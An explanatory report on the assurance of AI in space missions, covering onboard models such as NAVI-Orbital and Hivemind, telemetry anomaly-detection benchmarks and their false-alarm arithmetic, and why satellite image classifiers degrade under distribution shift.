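# Safety and assurance of AI in space systems: how satellite classifiers and autonomous spacecraft fail, drift and can be manipulated

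## What do AI models do in space missions, and why are they hard to vouch for?

Artificial intelligence in space systems mostly means trained models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules written by an engineer. Space agencies, armed forces and companies use them for three jobs. Some models look for faults in telemetry, the measurements (temperatures, voltages, currents) that a spacecraft reports about its state. Others interpret images from Earth observation satellites. A third group helps navigate or control a vehicle by working out its position and orientation or by choosing its next move. Many of these models run on the ground, but a growing number are onboard models, which run on the spacecraft's own processor. Since 2025, a few onboard models have steered satellites.

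Assurance means showing, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have decades of experience doing this for conventional flight software but much less for trained models, and that experience is hard to gain on a spacecraft.

### Training and inference

Most of these models are neural networks, which are long calculations with adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly gives the network examples with known answers, such as pictures labeled cloudy or clear, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. Controllers often learn by reinforcement learning instead, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward, usually in a simulator. Inference means running the finished model on new inputs, with the weights fixed.

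When a network with millions of weights mistakes a salt flat for a cloud, an inspector can't find the reason by reading its code. Engineers therefore judge the network mainly by counting its errors on examples it wasn't trained on. The result is good evidence of how it will handle inputs similar to those examples, but weak evidence of how it will handle anything else.

### Advising, selecting, commanding

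The harm a wrong answer does depends less on the model's job than on how much authority it has. At the lowest level, the model advises an operator. Boeing (2026) described a prototype that detects unusual behaviour on a spacecraft, runs quick self-checks and suggests fixes. Google DeepMind's *How Satlyt is building local AI for space with Gemma* describes a similar use by the company Satlyt, in which Gemma, a family of small Google models, turns raw telemetry and software error reports into a short diagnosis with a recommendation. An operator can reject bad advice but may have little to check it against, because such a summary is meant to avoid sending down the data behind it. If the model misses a fault, the operator gets no advice at all.

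At the next level, a model chooses which data to keep, because satellites collect more than they can send to the ground in a given period (their downlink budget). *Resuming Vision-Language Inference across Onboard Interruptions* (2026) cites an early example, the European satellite Φ-sat-1, which discarded cloudy pictures on board, along with later work on selecting high-value images. If the model discards a picture by mistake, the picture can't be recovered, and operators can't tell how often this happens unless the satellite also sends down a sample of its rejects.

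At the highest level, the model controls the spacecraft. Neural networks have turned small satellites in orbit for the University of Würzburg in 2025 and for the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which announced its flight in July 2026. A wrong command can take effect before the next radio contact, too soon for anyone on the ground to stop it.

Engineers can put a check between the command and the vehicle. In August 2026 the defence company Shield AI (2026) announced that its Hivemind software had run a satellite belonging to NOVI Space. Over test windows of 24 hours, SmallSat News (2026) reported, Hivemind managed imaging tasks, health checks, battery charge and pointing, and the satellite carried out 189 of its commands. Each had first passed a separate safety framework from the company Sedaro, which uses a predictive model of the spacecraft to test a decision before it takes effect.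 The 189 are the commands that got through. They tell us that the combined system worked, but not how often Hivemind proposed something unsafe. ("AI pilot" is also the company's label, and does not settle whether a trained model made the choices.)

The same software can move up a level. NASA's ASTRA (Underwood, Figueroa and colleagues, 2025) reads telemetry aboard the satellite LS-1. Its planned version 2.0 would also manage the satellite's power supply and switch off non-essential loads when generation runs low. Whether or not ASTRA contains a trained model, moving from reading telemetry to controlling power should trigger a new safety case, because evidence that a system diagnoses well doesn't show that it will act well.

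### NAVI-Orbital: a general-purpose model in orbit

NAVI-Orbital is software from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the satellite company Loft Orbital. It runs Gemma 3, a vision-language model that takes a picture and a written instruction and returns text. Such models cut the picture into patches, encode the patches as strings of numbers, and pass these to a language model that writes the answer. The preprint *NAVI-Orbital* (2026), by Juan Delfa Victoria and colleagues, reports that on 16 April 2026 the system classified and described scenes entirely on board the satellite YAM-9. The researchers know of no earlier vision-language model that did so in orbit.

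The published accuracy comes from a test on the ground. Gemma 3 correctly classified 88.16% of 7,960 pictures from AID, a public collection of aerial scenes, and got roughly 940 wrong. None of those pictures came from YAM-9's camera. In orbit, the model worked on uncorrected images from that camera without extra training on them. ScienceAlert's *This AI satellite can identify what it sees from space* reports only two live captures, which is too few to estimate its accuracy in orbit. A model that is right only 22% of the time would still get both right about once in twenty attempts. The researchers also didn't test adversarial prompts, which are instructions written to mislead the model, and they seem right to ask readers to treat the work as "a feasibility result rather than as a robustness characterization".

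Operators can give NAVI-Orbital a new task by editing a sentence and uploading it. To make older satellites recognise something new, they had to write command sequences, revalidate the onboard software and upload new program files. The new method is quicker, but it skips revalidation, the step at which somebody tested the change. *Post-Launch Capability Expansion of Vision-Language Models via Prompting for On-Orbit Spacecraft Inspection* (2026), a study of models that look for the parts of a spacecraft in images, found that the phrasing of the prompt materially changed performance. A new prompt is in effect a new configuration, so the 88% is little evidence of how well the system will perform with it.

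In the April demonstration, the model acted as an adviser, labelling pictures and answering questions. Loft Orbital wants satellites that watch a coastline for oil spills and report only when they find one. The same model would then act as a selector, and operators would not see the spills it missed.

### AstroForge's Solo: a mission without commands

The asteroid-mining company AstroForge wants to go much further. Wall (2026), in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*, describes the plan the company published in September 2026. AstroForge's autonomy system, Solo, sits on top of deterministic flight software, which is conventional code whose steps engineers fixed in advance. Solo is to fly first in shadow mode on the spacecraft DeepSpace-2, where it will receive live data and make decisions that the computer records but the spacecraft does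 not carry out. In 2027, another spacecraft, Autonomy-1, is to separate from its rocket and then complete its whole mission without any commands from the ground.

As of mid-November 2026, neither mission had flown. Gialich, in *We Built the Spacecraft*, AstroForge's own account of the assembly, gave the fourth quarter of 2026 as the launch date for DeepSpace-2. But DeepSpace-2 is due to launch with IM-3, Intuitive Machines' Moon lander, and Foust (2026), in *Dodging bullets and firing blanks*, reported in late October that IM-3 would not launch in 2026. On 14 November, Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026) still described IM-3 as a mission in preparation. Solo's shadow-mode test will presumably be delayed too. If Autonomy-1 is not delayed as well, AstroForge will have less time to learn from the first flight before it relies on Solo in the second.

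The table sorts these systems by how much authority they have and includes one plan for satellite servicing. SpaceNews' *EraDrive and Northrop Grumman collaborate on AI-enabled autonomy* reported that the two companies intend to use AI for rendezvous with other satellites. Rendezvous depends on pose estimation, which means working out another object's position and orientation from images.

| Authority | System | Status and date | Source |
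|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | Boeing's fault-finding application | Planned; prototype, January 2026 | Boeing |
| Advises | NAVI-Orbital on YAM-9 | Flown, April 2026 | *NAVI-Orbital* |
| Selects | Cloud filter on Φ-sat-1 | Flown, 2020 | *Resuming Vision-Language Inference across Onboard Interruptions* |
| Commands, after a separate check | Hivemind on a NOVI Space satellite | Flown; announced August 2026 | Shield AI |
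| Commands | AFRL's neural network on a small satellite | Flown; announced July 2026 | AFRL |
| Would overrule that network | AFRL's watchdog and guardrails | Flown in shadow mode; announced July 2026 | AFRL |
| Would command | Solo on DeepSpace-2 | Shadow mode planned; launch no longer expected in 2026 | Wall |
| Commands | Solo on Autonomy-1 | Planned, 2027 | Wall |
| Commands | EraDrive and Northrop Grumman's rendezvous system | Planned; reported April 2026 | SpaceNews |

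### What makes space different

A satellite in low orbit passes over a given ground station for about ten minutes at a time, and between passes it operates without contact with operators. This is the main argument for putting models on board, but it also means their mistakes last longer than they would on the ground.

Short contact also makes a model hard to correct. *Flight Demonstration of On-Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT Nanosatellite* (Joukhadar, Ortiz del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process, in which operators download full-resolution images, have people label them, retrain the model on Earth and send up new weights. Bandwidth, power, heat and short operating windows all constrain this process, so developers often freeze their models at launch. By rough calculation, sending 4 gigabytes of weights over a link of 256 kilobits per second takes about 35 hours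 of contact, or some 210 ten-minute passes. Prompts are popular with developers partly because a sentence takes almost no time to send.

Power and cooling limit the size of the model a spacecraft can run. YAM-9, launched in autumn 2025, carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin AGX, a compact computer for robots and vehicles (Fernholz, 2026, *A satellite just learned to find things on its own*). The limit is rising, and the satellite Starcloud-1 carries an Nvidia H100, a chip built for data centres. Most spacecraft have nothing comparable, so their developers must choose a small model or compress a large one. If they compress a model, they must test it again, because the compressed version is the one that flies.

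Radiation can also cause errors that are rare in desktop computers. A fast particle that strikes a memory chip can flip a stored bit. If that bit is part of one of the model's weights, the spacecraft then has a slightly different model from the one engineers tested.

A serious fault can end a space mission when no technician can reach the spacecraft. *Starfish Space loses contact with 1st 'Otter' servicing spacecraft* (Wall, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Starfish Space, NASA and their partner Astro Digital had given up Otter 24C as unrecoverable after a glitch in orbit. Nobody has blamed AI for the loss. Researchers had more protection against failure when they tested AI-assisted control on Astrobee, a free-flying robot inside the International Space Station (Stanford University, 2025). They ran 18 trajectories in about four hours, using virtual obstacles so that the robot could not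 hit anything real. They also kept a second robot in reserve and let operators abort any run. A spacecraft outside the station has no spare alongside it and usually cannot repeat a manoeuvre enough times to produce reliable statistics.

Engineers have good reason to value evidence from flight. Sun Hur-Diaz, who leads work on the autoNGC navigation software, told NASA after a test at the Moon, "To really demonstrate that something works, you have to fly it." But a flight yields few trials. Real faults are rarer still because operators work hard to prevent them, so a fault-finding model has to learn mostly from healthy telemetry and simulated failures. A carmaker can test an AI model on a thousand identical cars, but many spacecraft are one of a kind. The records of one satellite may describe the next one poorly, and a new design has no records.

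Duplicating hardware, the traditional protection against failure, does not prevent a model's errors either. AstroForge designed the electronics of DeepSpace-2 so that the spacecraft can lose any single computer, cable or sensor and still finish its mission. This is sound practice against broken parts, but if a model misreads a picture, two working computers that run the same weights on that picture will make the same mistake.

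### Three ways of going wrong

A model can fail without any tampering, under expected conditions and on the inputs it was meant to handle. In the study of spacecraft inspection, models had to find parts of a spacecraft in images without any training for that task. The researchers scored them by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the parts with fewer false alarms. The score was 0.639 for spacecraft bodies and 0.081 for thrusters. A spacecraft that approaches another satellite to inspect it needs to know where the thrusters are, and a single figure averaged over all parts would have hidden that weakness.

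In drift, the model stays the same while its inputs change. A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model receives in use and the data it was trained on, and drift is a distribution shift that develops over time. For example, if a thin film of contamination builds up on a camera lens, the pictures lose contrast month by month, and a cloud filter that worked well at launch may begin to throw away clear scenes. Drift does not always reduce accuracy, so an operator who detects it still has to check whether the filter has become less accurate.

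Manipulation is a deliberate attempt to make a model produce a wrong result. An attacker might lay a printed pattern over a parked aircraft so that a classifier reports an empty runway. This requires access to the ground the satellite photographs, but not to the satellite itself. Other attackers might alter the image, the training data or the prompt.

Ordinary failure, drift and manipulation each require different evidence. A large, representative test before launch can measure ordinary failure but not drift, which has not happened yet, so someone has to keep checking the model in orbit against answers obtained another way. An average error rate is little help against manipulation, because a model that is right on 99% of ordinary pictures can still be wrong on every picture an attacker chooses. A missed aircraft looks the same to the operator in all three cases, and without the original image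 and a record of the model's past performance, the operator may be unable to tell which one occurred.

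## How reliably do models find faults in satellite telemetry?

Models find many of the faults in recorded telemetry, but most models also raise far more false alarms than operators can check. They perform best when engineers choose a few related channels (a channel is one measurement over time, such as a battery's temperature) and much worse when they process every channel at once. Nearly all of these results come from replaying archived data from past missions, not from live use in a control room.

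### What fixed limits miss

Operators usually start by giving each channel a lower and an upper limit. If a battery should stay between 0 and 30 °C, a reading of 31 °C sets off an alarm. The check takes almost no computing power, and the reason for an alarm is obvious. In *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry*, Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024) concede that this method works surprisingly often.

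But a fault that keeps every reading inside the limits goes unnoticed. The benchmark (ESA-ADB) includes 196 faults and other unusual events from one satellite. In 83 of them (42%), every channel stayed within the range it covers in normal operation. Limits wide enough to pass all normal readings would miss all 83. Tighter limits would catch some of them but would also raise alarms on healthy readings.

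Some faults appear only when an engineer compares channels. During an anomaly that lasted almost ten hours on another satellite, two channels moved apart, though neither looked wrong by itself. Engineers mostly find such faults by eye, which is slow and expensive, and they miss some.

### Forecasting and reconstruction

Learned detectors measure how far new telemetry departs from the healthy telemetry they trained on. There are two main ways to do this.

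The first is to forecast. Telemanom, a detector built by NASA engineers that most later work uses as a reference, forecasts with an LSTM, a type of neural network that carries information from one time step to the next. The network reads the last 250 measurements from several channels and predicts the next ten. When the real values arrive, the software subtracts the forecast from them. It smooths these errors over time, so that one noisy reading matters less, and raises an alarm if the smoothed error is too large. The weakness is that the network cannot predict from past telemetry when an operator is about to send a command.

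The other way is to reconstruct the telemetry with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a stretch of data into a few numbers and then rebuilds the stretch from them. Those numbers can capture only the patterns that were common in training, so the network reproduces a healthy stretch almost unchanged but distorts an unfamiliar one. The detector raises an alarm when the distortion is large. The autoencoder in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) compresses 64 time steps at a time into 16 numbers.

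Both methods assume that the network handles faults badly, so a better network isn't necessarily a better detector. It may forecast or rebuild the faults well too. *Beyond Earthbound Benchmarks* (2026) reports a test of four large forecasting models on ESA-ADB telemetry that they had never trained on. Most of them beat the simple rule of repeating the previous cycle. The test measured forecast accuracy, and we can't tell from that how many faults the models would catch.

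### Setting the alarm threshold

Models that forecast or reconstruct telemetry produce an error, which must be compared with a threshold to decide whether to flag a fault. A common rule sets the threshold at three or five standard deviations from the mean error. If errors followed a bell curve, 99.7% of them would lie within three standard deviations of the mean. Telemetry errors often don't follow a bell curve, and the difference matters most for the rare large errors.

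Alcarria and colleagues use extreme value theory instead, which models only the largest values. They find the level *u* that 2% of recent error scores exceed, and fit a curve to the amounts by which those scores exceed it. From the curve they calculate the threshold *T* that a chosen share α of scores should exceed:

T = u + (σ/ξ) × [(p/α)^ξ − 1]

Here p is the share of scores above u (2%), α is 1%, and σ and ξ describe how wide the distribution's tail is and how slowly it thins out. The threshold rises when the worst errors grow. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would be high, and the researchers warn that the method aims for 1% but does not guarantee it.

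### The false-alarm arithmetic

Suppose a detector checks 100 channels every ten minutes for 30 days, which makes 100 × 144 × 30 = 432,000 checks. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check, it raises about 432 false alarms, or 14 a day. If one real fault occurs in that month and the detector has a 90% chance of catching it, we should expect 0.9 real alarms among roughly 433, or about 0.2%.

Catching every fault would hardly improve this figure. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would leave 43 false alarms and raise the share of alarms that are real to about 2%. So when faults are rare, the false-alarm rate matters much more than the catch rate in deciding whether an alarm is worth checking.

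Operators don't have to answer every check separately, since software can merge neighbouring alarms into one event. Alcarria and colleagues merge alarms less than six hours apart, on the advice of satellite operations centres. How much this helps depends on how the false alarms fall:

- If a noisy sensor produces them in runs of twelve checks, the 432 alarms shrink to 36 events, and about 2.4% of events are real.
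- If they fall at random and the software merges only alarms on the same channel, few lie close enough together, and more than 400 events remain.
- If they fall at random and the software merges across all channels, the average gap is only 100 minutes. The alarms fuse into about a dozen blocks that cover more than 80% of the month.

The last case has the fewest events but is the least useful, because a real fault would probably begin while an alarm was already on. Merging across channels makes more sense when one cause disturbs many channels at once. A real fault usually lasts for many checks, so the detector has several chances to catch it and the operator still sees only one event.

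Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2025), in *The Making of the European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection*, asked operations engineers what they wanted from a detector. All of them said the main problem with existing systems was too many false alarms. Engineers who have checked a few hundred false alarms will understandably start to ignore new ones.

### Why earlier results looked better

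Many papers on neural detectors report F1 scores above 0.9. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of faults found), and a perfect score is 1. These high scores came largely from poor test data and lenient scoring.

For years, researchers tested anomaly detectors on two public NASA datasets, from the SMAP satellite and the Mars Science Laboratory rover, which together contain 105 labelled anomalies. According to *The OPS-SAT benchmark for detecting anomalies in satellite telemetry* (Ruszczak, Kotowski and colleagues, 2024), researchers now broadly agree that nobody should use these datasets to compare detectors, because many of the anomalies are trivial to find, some labels are wrong, and anomalies are unrealistically common.

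The generous counting method is called point adjustment. If a detector flags a single measurement during a fault, it gets credit for every measurement in that fault. Defenders of the method correctly argue that one alarm is enough to make an engineer look at the whole fault, but that only justifies counting the fault once, rather than hundreds of times.

If 1,000 of 2,000 measurements belong to one long fault, a detector that flags 1% of measurements at random will flag about ten faulty measurements and ten healthy ones. Half of its flags are right, but it finds only 1% of the faulty measurements, so its F1 score is about 0.02. Point adjustment counts all 1,000 faulty measurements as found because at least one of them was flagged. This raises precision to 1,000 out of 1,010, recall to 1 and F1 to 0.995.

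Herrmann, Bieber and colleagues showed in *Unmasking overestimation* (2024) that this also happens on real data. They compared three neural detectors and four older statistical ones with deliberately crude baselines, one of which flagged 1% of time steps at random. They used the two NASA datasets and telemetry from the reaction wheels (spinning wheels that turn a satellite) on ESA's Sentinel-1 satellites. Under point adjustment, the random baseline beat every method except Telemanom's LSTM.

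The researchers then switched to a score that credits each fault once. Under this score, the most complex detector, the Anomaly Transformer, did worse on all three datasets than a baseline that only measured the size of the raw signal. The LSTM almost always ranked first and scored perfectly on Sentinel-1. But the Sentinel-1 data contain only seven anomalies, in a simple part with one channel that clearly shows faults, and the researchers doubt that the result would hold for more complicated equipment.

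They also found that many earlier papers had chosen the alarm threshold using the test data. An operator can't do this, because the faults haven't happened yet. Their own comparison partly shares this problem, because they gave each method the threshold that maximised its F1 score in order to treat all methods equally. Their preferred score is also still flawed. In one Sentinel-1 example, two detectors were in alarm for almost the entire period, and both scored 0.61.

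### The European Space Agency benchmark

ESA-ADB fixes several of these problems. It contains anonymised telemetry from two real missions. Mission 1 has 76 channels, 118 anomalies and 78 rare nominal events, which are unusual changes that operators expected or planned, such as manoeuvres, resets or eclipses. Mission 2 has 100 channels, 31 anomalies and 613 rare nominal events. Algorithms train on the first half of each mission and are tested on the second, so they can't learn from future data. ESA also stretched the timelines by a secret factor to hide the satellites' identities, so outsiders can't convert the results into false alarms per day.

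Engineers' fault reports were a poor basis for labels because they give only rough times and list few of the affected channels. Operations engineers and machine-learning specialists went through the signals by hand and labelled each channel separately. They also ran detectors over the data and discussed what they flagged, most of which was planned operations. This surely improved the labels, but it may also have biased them towards the kinds of event that such detectors can find.

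The main score reflects what the engineers asked for. An alarm counts as correct if it overlaps an event at all, and each event counts once, however long it lasts. Precision P is the share of alarms that are correct, multiplied by the share of normal time that is free of alarms. The multiplication closes the hole in the Sentinel-1 example, because a detector that is always in alarm now scores zero. With recall R, the score is

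F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

which gives precision more weight than recall. These are the best results on each set of channels:

| Telemetry | Best algorithm | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission 1, 6 channels | Telemanom, small errors ignored | 0.999 | 0.424 | 0.786 |
| Mission 1, all channels | Telemanom, small errors ignored | 0.050 | 0.870 | 0.061 |
| Mission 2, 11 channels | Windowed isolation forest | 0.951 | 0.940 | 0.949 |
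| Mission 2, all channels | Five standard deviations from the mean | 0.203 | 0.972 | 0.241 |

(An isolation forest is an older statistical method that looks for data points which a few random cuts separate from the rest.)

On all channels, the detectors find most events but raise so many false alarms that the real events are hard to pick out. Each extra channel adds another chance of a false alarm, and because channels depend on one another, a false alarm on one often spreads to others. DC-VAE, a modern neural reconstruction method, scored no higher than 0.08 on any of the four sets. On the full Mission 2 data, the best method was a rule simple enough to program in a few hours. Kotowski and colleagues mostly used default settings, so careful tuning would probably raise some of these scores.

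Telemanom's results depended more on its error threshold than on its network. On the six Mission 1 channels, it at first found 89% of events with a precision of 0.148. When the researchers set it to ignore all smoothed errors below 0.007, without changing the network, precision rose to 0.999 and the share of events it found fell to 42%. They chose 0.007 by looking at errors in the training data of both missions, and they call the choice highly subjective. The operator of a new satellite would have to find a different value.

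The high score on Mission 2 also overstates how well the algorithm finds faults. None of the algorithms can tell a fault from a planned operation, so the table counts both as events to find. Planned operations make up 95% of events in Mission 2, so a detector that flagged all 644 events and nothing else would get a perfect score, even though only one alarm in 21 would concern an actual fault. When the researchers counted only anomalies, no algorithm could accurately pick out the nine in the test data. Results on this measure were better for Mission 1, where Telemanom with its small errors ignored scored 0.968 for anomalies alone, so most of the events it missed were presumably ones that operators would not want to be alerted to.

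### OPS-SAT

The OPS-SAT benchmark is an easier test because a detector only has to label short pieces of telemetry as normal or anomalous, rather than monitor a continuous stream. The telemetry comes from OPS-SAT, a small ESA satellite that served as a flying laboratory from 2019 until it re-entered the atmosphere in May 2024. Its engineers selected 2,123 pieces from nine channels, and 20% of them are anomalous.

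Ruszczak and colleagues tested 30 algorithms on 529 of the pieces. The best, a plain neural network trained on labelled anomalies, missed eight of 113 anomalies and made four false alarms, for a precision of 0.963. The best method trained without labels found only 57.5% of anomalies.

That precision depends on how common anomalies are. The network raised four false alarms on 416 normal pieces, a rate of about 1%. If one piece in 1,000 were anomalous instead of one in five, only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. The researchers also split the data at random rather than by date, so the network had trained on examples from the whole mission before the test. The benchmark scores come from recorded data on the ground, although an earlier detector that uses the same kind of summary statistics did run on board OPS-SAT.

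### When normal changes

A detector compares current telemetry with past telemetry that may no longer show what is normal. Solar panels and batteries wear out, a satellite enters a new phase of its mission, and operators send commands they have never sent before. The last 18 months of Mission 1 include severe drift in three groups of channels, all of it in the half of the data not used for training. Rapid changes in how often a channel reports can also cause false alarms, as they did for many algorithms on three days in Mission 1.

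Commands are a particular problem because the same signal can be normal or a fault depending on what the spacecraft was told to do. A reset, for example, is routine if an operator ordered it and a fault otherwise. A detector can tell the two apart only if it receives the commands as well as the telemetry and was trained on enough examples of each case, and there are no examples for a new command.

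Alcarria and colleagues deal with drift by retraining their detector every month on the previous month's telemetry. It needs no labels and can start in the second month of a mission. But wear in a reaction wheel increases friction gradually and may end in failure. A detector retrained every month could treat each small increase as normal and never raise an alarm. An attacker who can alter the training data could create such a blind spot on purpose. The researchers filter out extreme values before each retraining, which protects against sudden faults more than slow ones.

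Their threshold adapts much more slowly than their network. Each month it moves only 5% of the way towards its newly calculated value, so after a lasting jump in the error scores, it would take more than a year to cover half the distance. This keeps the threshold from shifting with every disturbance, but it could also cause many months of false alarms if retraining doesn't bring the errors back down.

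The F0.5 score on Mission 1, averaged over time, was 0.700. The running score was above 0.9 early in the mission, when many similar events occurred close together, and fell as events became rarer and more varied. So performance in the later years must have been worse than the final average.

### One mission's detector on another mission

The same study shows most clearly how much two satellites can differ. Alcarria and colleagues calculated how much each sensor varies relative to its average value. Averaged across sensors, the result was 0.13 for Mission 1 and 1.27 for Mission 2. Mission 1's faults tend to be small departures from a smooth signal, while Mission 2 jumps between distinct operating states. When they shuffled the mission labels 200 times, no shuffle produced a difference between the two groups as large as the real one.

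They concluded that one type of detector was not enough, so they used the autoencoder only for Mission 1. For Mission 2, they sorted normal readings into clusters, one for each operating state, and flagged readings that were far from a cluster's centre or had few close neighbours. This second detector scored 0.698, almost the same as the first, but its alarm was on for about a fifth of normal operating time, or about six days in a 30-day month. An earlier industrial system they cite scored 0.882 on Mission 2 but only 0.424 on Mission 1.

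*Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal with networks trained on labelled faults. Of the three designs tested on all channels, a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each related channel, scored highest on Mission 1 (0.781) and lowest on Mission 2 (0.172). A simpler network that looks for patterns of several lengths scored 0.597 on Mission 1 and had the highest score on Mission 2 (0.279).

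I would trust the ranking more than the numbers.

The study reports an event-based accuracy of 0.98 for the graph attention network on Mission 1, but its own formula gives about 0.56 when applied to the network's precision and recall. The researchers seem to have counted single time steps instead of events for at least some of their figures, and one row of results is the same for both missions. Their scores therefore shouldn't be compared with those of ESA-ADB.

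Both studies tested each detector only on the mission it was trained on. A detector trained on one satellite would presumably have done worse on the other. Choosing the right type of detector for a new satellite is also hard. Alcarria and colleagues chose theirs after analysing both missions from beginning to end, which the operator of a new satellite can't do. They suggest starting with generic detectors until enough telemetry has accumulated. But generic detectors performed poorly in their preliminary experiments, so a new satellite would have its weakest monitoring in its first months.

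## Why does an image classifier get worse in orbit, and who would notice?

An image classifier usually gets worse in orbit because the pictures it receives there differ from the ones its developers trained it on. This is hard to avoid, since a new camera can't take pictures from space before launch. The errors can go unnoticed for a long time if the classifier selects which pictures people on the ground receive.

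### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Let X stand for a picture and Y for its correct label, such as "cloudy" or "clear".

In covariate shift, the mix of images P(X) changes, but the correct label for any given image does not. For example, a cloud filter trained mostly on farmland may label Antarctic ice as cloud, because its training data included few images of bright ground under a clear sky.

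In label shift, P(Y) changes. Some classes become more or less common, but each class looks the same as before. Suppose a filter discards 95% of cloudy scenes and wrongly discards 5% of clear ones. When half of all scenes are cloudy, 5% of the discarded scenes are clear. In a dry season, when only 10% of scenes are cloudy, that share rises to 32%.

In concept drift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same picture should now get a different label. For example, an operator might first define "cloudy" as more than 70% cloud cover and later lower the limit to 30%. The correct label for a picture half covered by cloud would then change from "clear" to "cloudy".

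Correcting for covariate shift requires training pictures from the new conditions. For label shift, moving the filter's decision threshold may be enough, but after concept drift some of the old labels are wrong and somebody has to redo them. These shifts often occur together. For example, as a sensor loses sensitivity, its pictures get darker (covariate shift), and a given pixel value corresponds to brighter ground than before (concept drift).

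### Φ-sat-1's cloud filter

Clouds cover about two thirds of the Earth at any time, so a satellite that discards cloudy pictures can save much of its downlink capacity. ESA launched Φ-sat-1 in September 2020 to try this with a neural network called CloudScout. There were not yet enough pictures from the satellite's camera, HyperScout-2, to train the network, so the developers used pictures from Sentinel-2, an older European mission, processed to resemble HyperScout-2's. On test pictures of this kind, the network was right 92% of the time. About 1% of all scenes were false positives, clear scenes that it labelled cloudy.

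*CloudScout* lists the mission's requirements as at least 85% accuracy, at most 1.2% false positives and a file of at most 5 MB. The file had to be small so that operators could replace the network by radio. The limit on false positives is much stricter than the limit on errors overall because a false positive discards a clear picture for good, while a missed cloudy picture only wastes some of the downlink.

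In orbit, the network sorted real HyperScout-2 pictures instead of imitations. SatNews (2020) reported that the satellite at first kept every picture and recorded the network's decision on each, so the team on the ground could check the decisions. ESA (2020) then announced that the network had correctly sorted the first pictures, but gave no percentage. Giuffrida, Fanucci and Meoni (2021), in *The Φ-Sat-1 mission*, call AI a reliable and accurate tool for the job and describe a version of the network that marks clouds within a picture. An accuracy figure for Φ-sat-1's own pictures is hard to find. The 92% comes from imitations, and the best substitutes are tests of the same network on another satellite's pictures and of another network on the same model of camera.

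### How far accuracy falls

In *Domain Adaptation for Satellite-Borne Hyperspectral Cloud Detection* (2023), Du, Doan and colleagues rebuilt CloudScout, trained it on images from Sentinel-2 and tested it on images from Landsat 9, an American satellite with several colour bands that closely match Sentinel-2's. They also tried ResNet50, a much larger network.

In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) ran a similar test on three public collections of aerial scenes. They trained networks on one collection, RESISC45, and tested them on the other two, using only the classes the collections share. They were interested in drones. The collections differ in both geography and how the pictures were taken, so the results can't be attributed to geography alone.

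| Network | Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on new data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudScout, 3 bands | Sentinel-2 | Landsat 9 | 92.07% | 66.40% | Du and colleagues, 2023 |
| CloudScout, 8 bands | Sentinel-2 | Landsat 9 | 92.41% | 52.00% | Du and colleagues, 2023 |
| ResNet50, 3 bands | Sentinel-2 | Landsat 9 | 93.10% | 90.80% | Du and colleagues, 2023 |
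| ResNet-18 | RESISC45 | AID | 97.47% | 88.21% | Almansour and Tonguz |
| ResNet-18 | RESISC45 | UC Merced | 98.21% | 84.37% | Almansour and Tonguz |
| ViT-B/16 | RESISC45 | UC Merced | 98.84% | 91.47% | Almansour and Tonguz |

The two CloudScout versions made opposite errors. With three bands, false positives stayed at 0.80%, so almost all the errors were cloudy scenes passed as clear, which made up about a third of the whole test set. This version would have clogged the downlink with cloudy images. With eight bands, every error was a clear scene labelled cloudy, as would happen if the network labelled everything cloudy. That version would have discarded all or nearly all the usable images.

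ResNet50 lost little accuracy with three bands, so it might have needed replacing less often. But Φ-sat-1's size limit, which kept the network easy to replace, ruled it out. ResNet50 takes up 94 MB, almost 19 times what the limit allowed.

The Australian satellite Kanyini, launched in August 2024, also carried a HyperScout-2. In *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model*, Du, Del Prete and colleagues (2025) took a compressed general-purpose model for Earth images, trained its cloud classifier on Sentinel-2 pictures and tested it on real Kanyini pictures. The classifier was right 39.77% of the time. Their later results imply that only about 30% of the test pictures were cloudy, so a filter that kept every picture would have been right about 70% of the time. After they retrained the classifier on labelled Kanyini pictures, its accuracy rose to 97.22%.

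The result shows that a model can do well on Sentinel-2 images and be useless on HyperScout-2 images until somebody adapts it. It doesn't measure Φ-sat-1's accuracy, because Φ-sat-1 used a different network. The network tested here ran on the ground because a fault had cut off Kanyini's camera in mid-2025.

But the same change of camera didn't make flood mapping worse. Before any retraining, the overlap between predicted and actual water was 8.5% higher on Kanyini's images than on the kind the model was trained on.

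### Where the differences come from

Φsat-2, ESA's next AI satellite, carries the best-documented example of a model whose developers had only simulated pictures from its camera. *Onboard Marine Anomaly Detection on Φsat-2* (Szywala, Goudemant and colleagues, 2026) describes the software, which looks for algal blooms, sediment plumes and oil spills. It cuts a picture into small patches, keeps those with enough sea, compresses each into 16 numbers and scores how far these are from the values for normal sea. Before launch, the team trained it on Sentinel-2 pictures that a simulator had converted to resemble Φsat-2's.

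The software ran as intended. Its scores in the mission's software environment differed from those on an ordinary computer by 0.0006 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. But on the first two real pictures the team tried, it marked large areas of ordinary sea as anomalous, mostly as sediment.

Comparing the scores could not have revealed this, because the comparison ran the same model twice on the same picture. Szywala and colleagues call such a check functional validation and distinguish it from scientific validation, which tests whether the detections are right. An announcement that a model "ran successfully in orbit" may refer only to functional validation.

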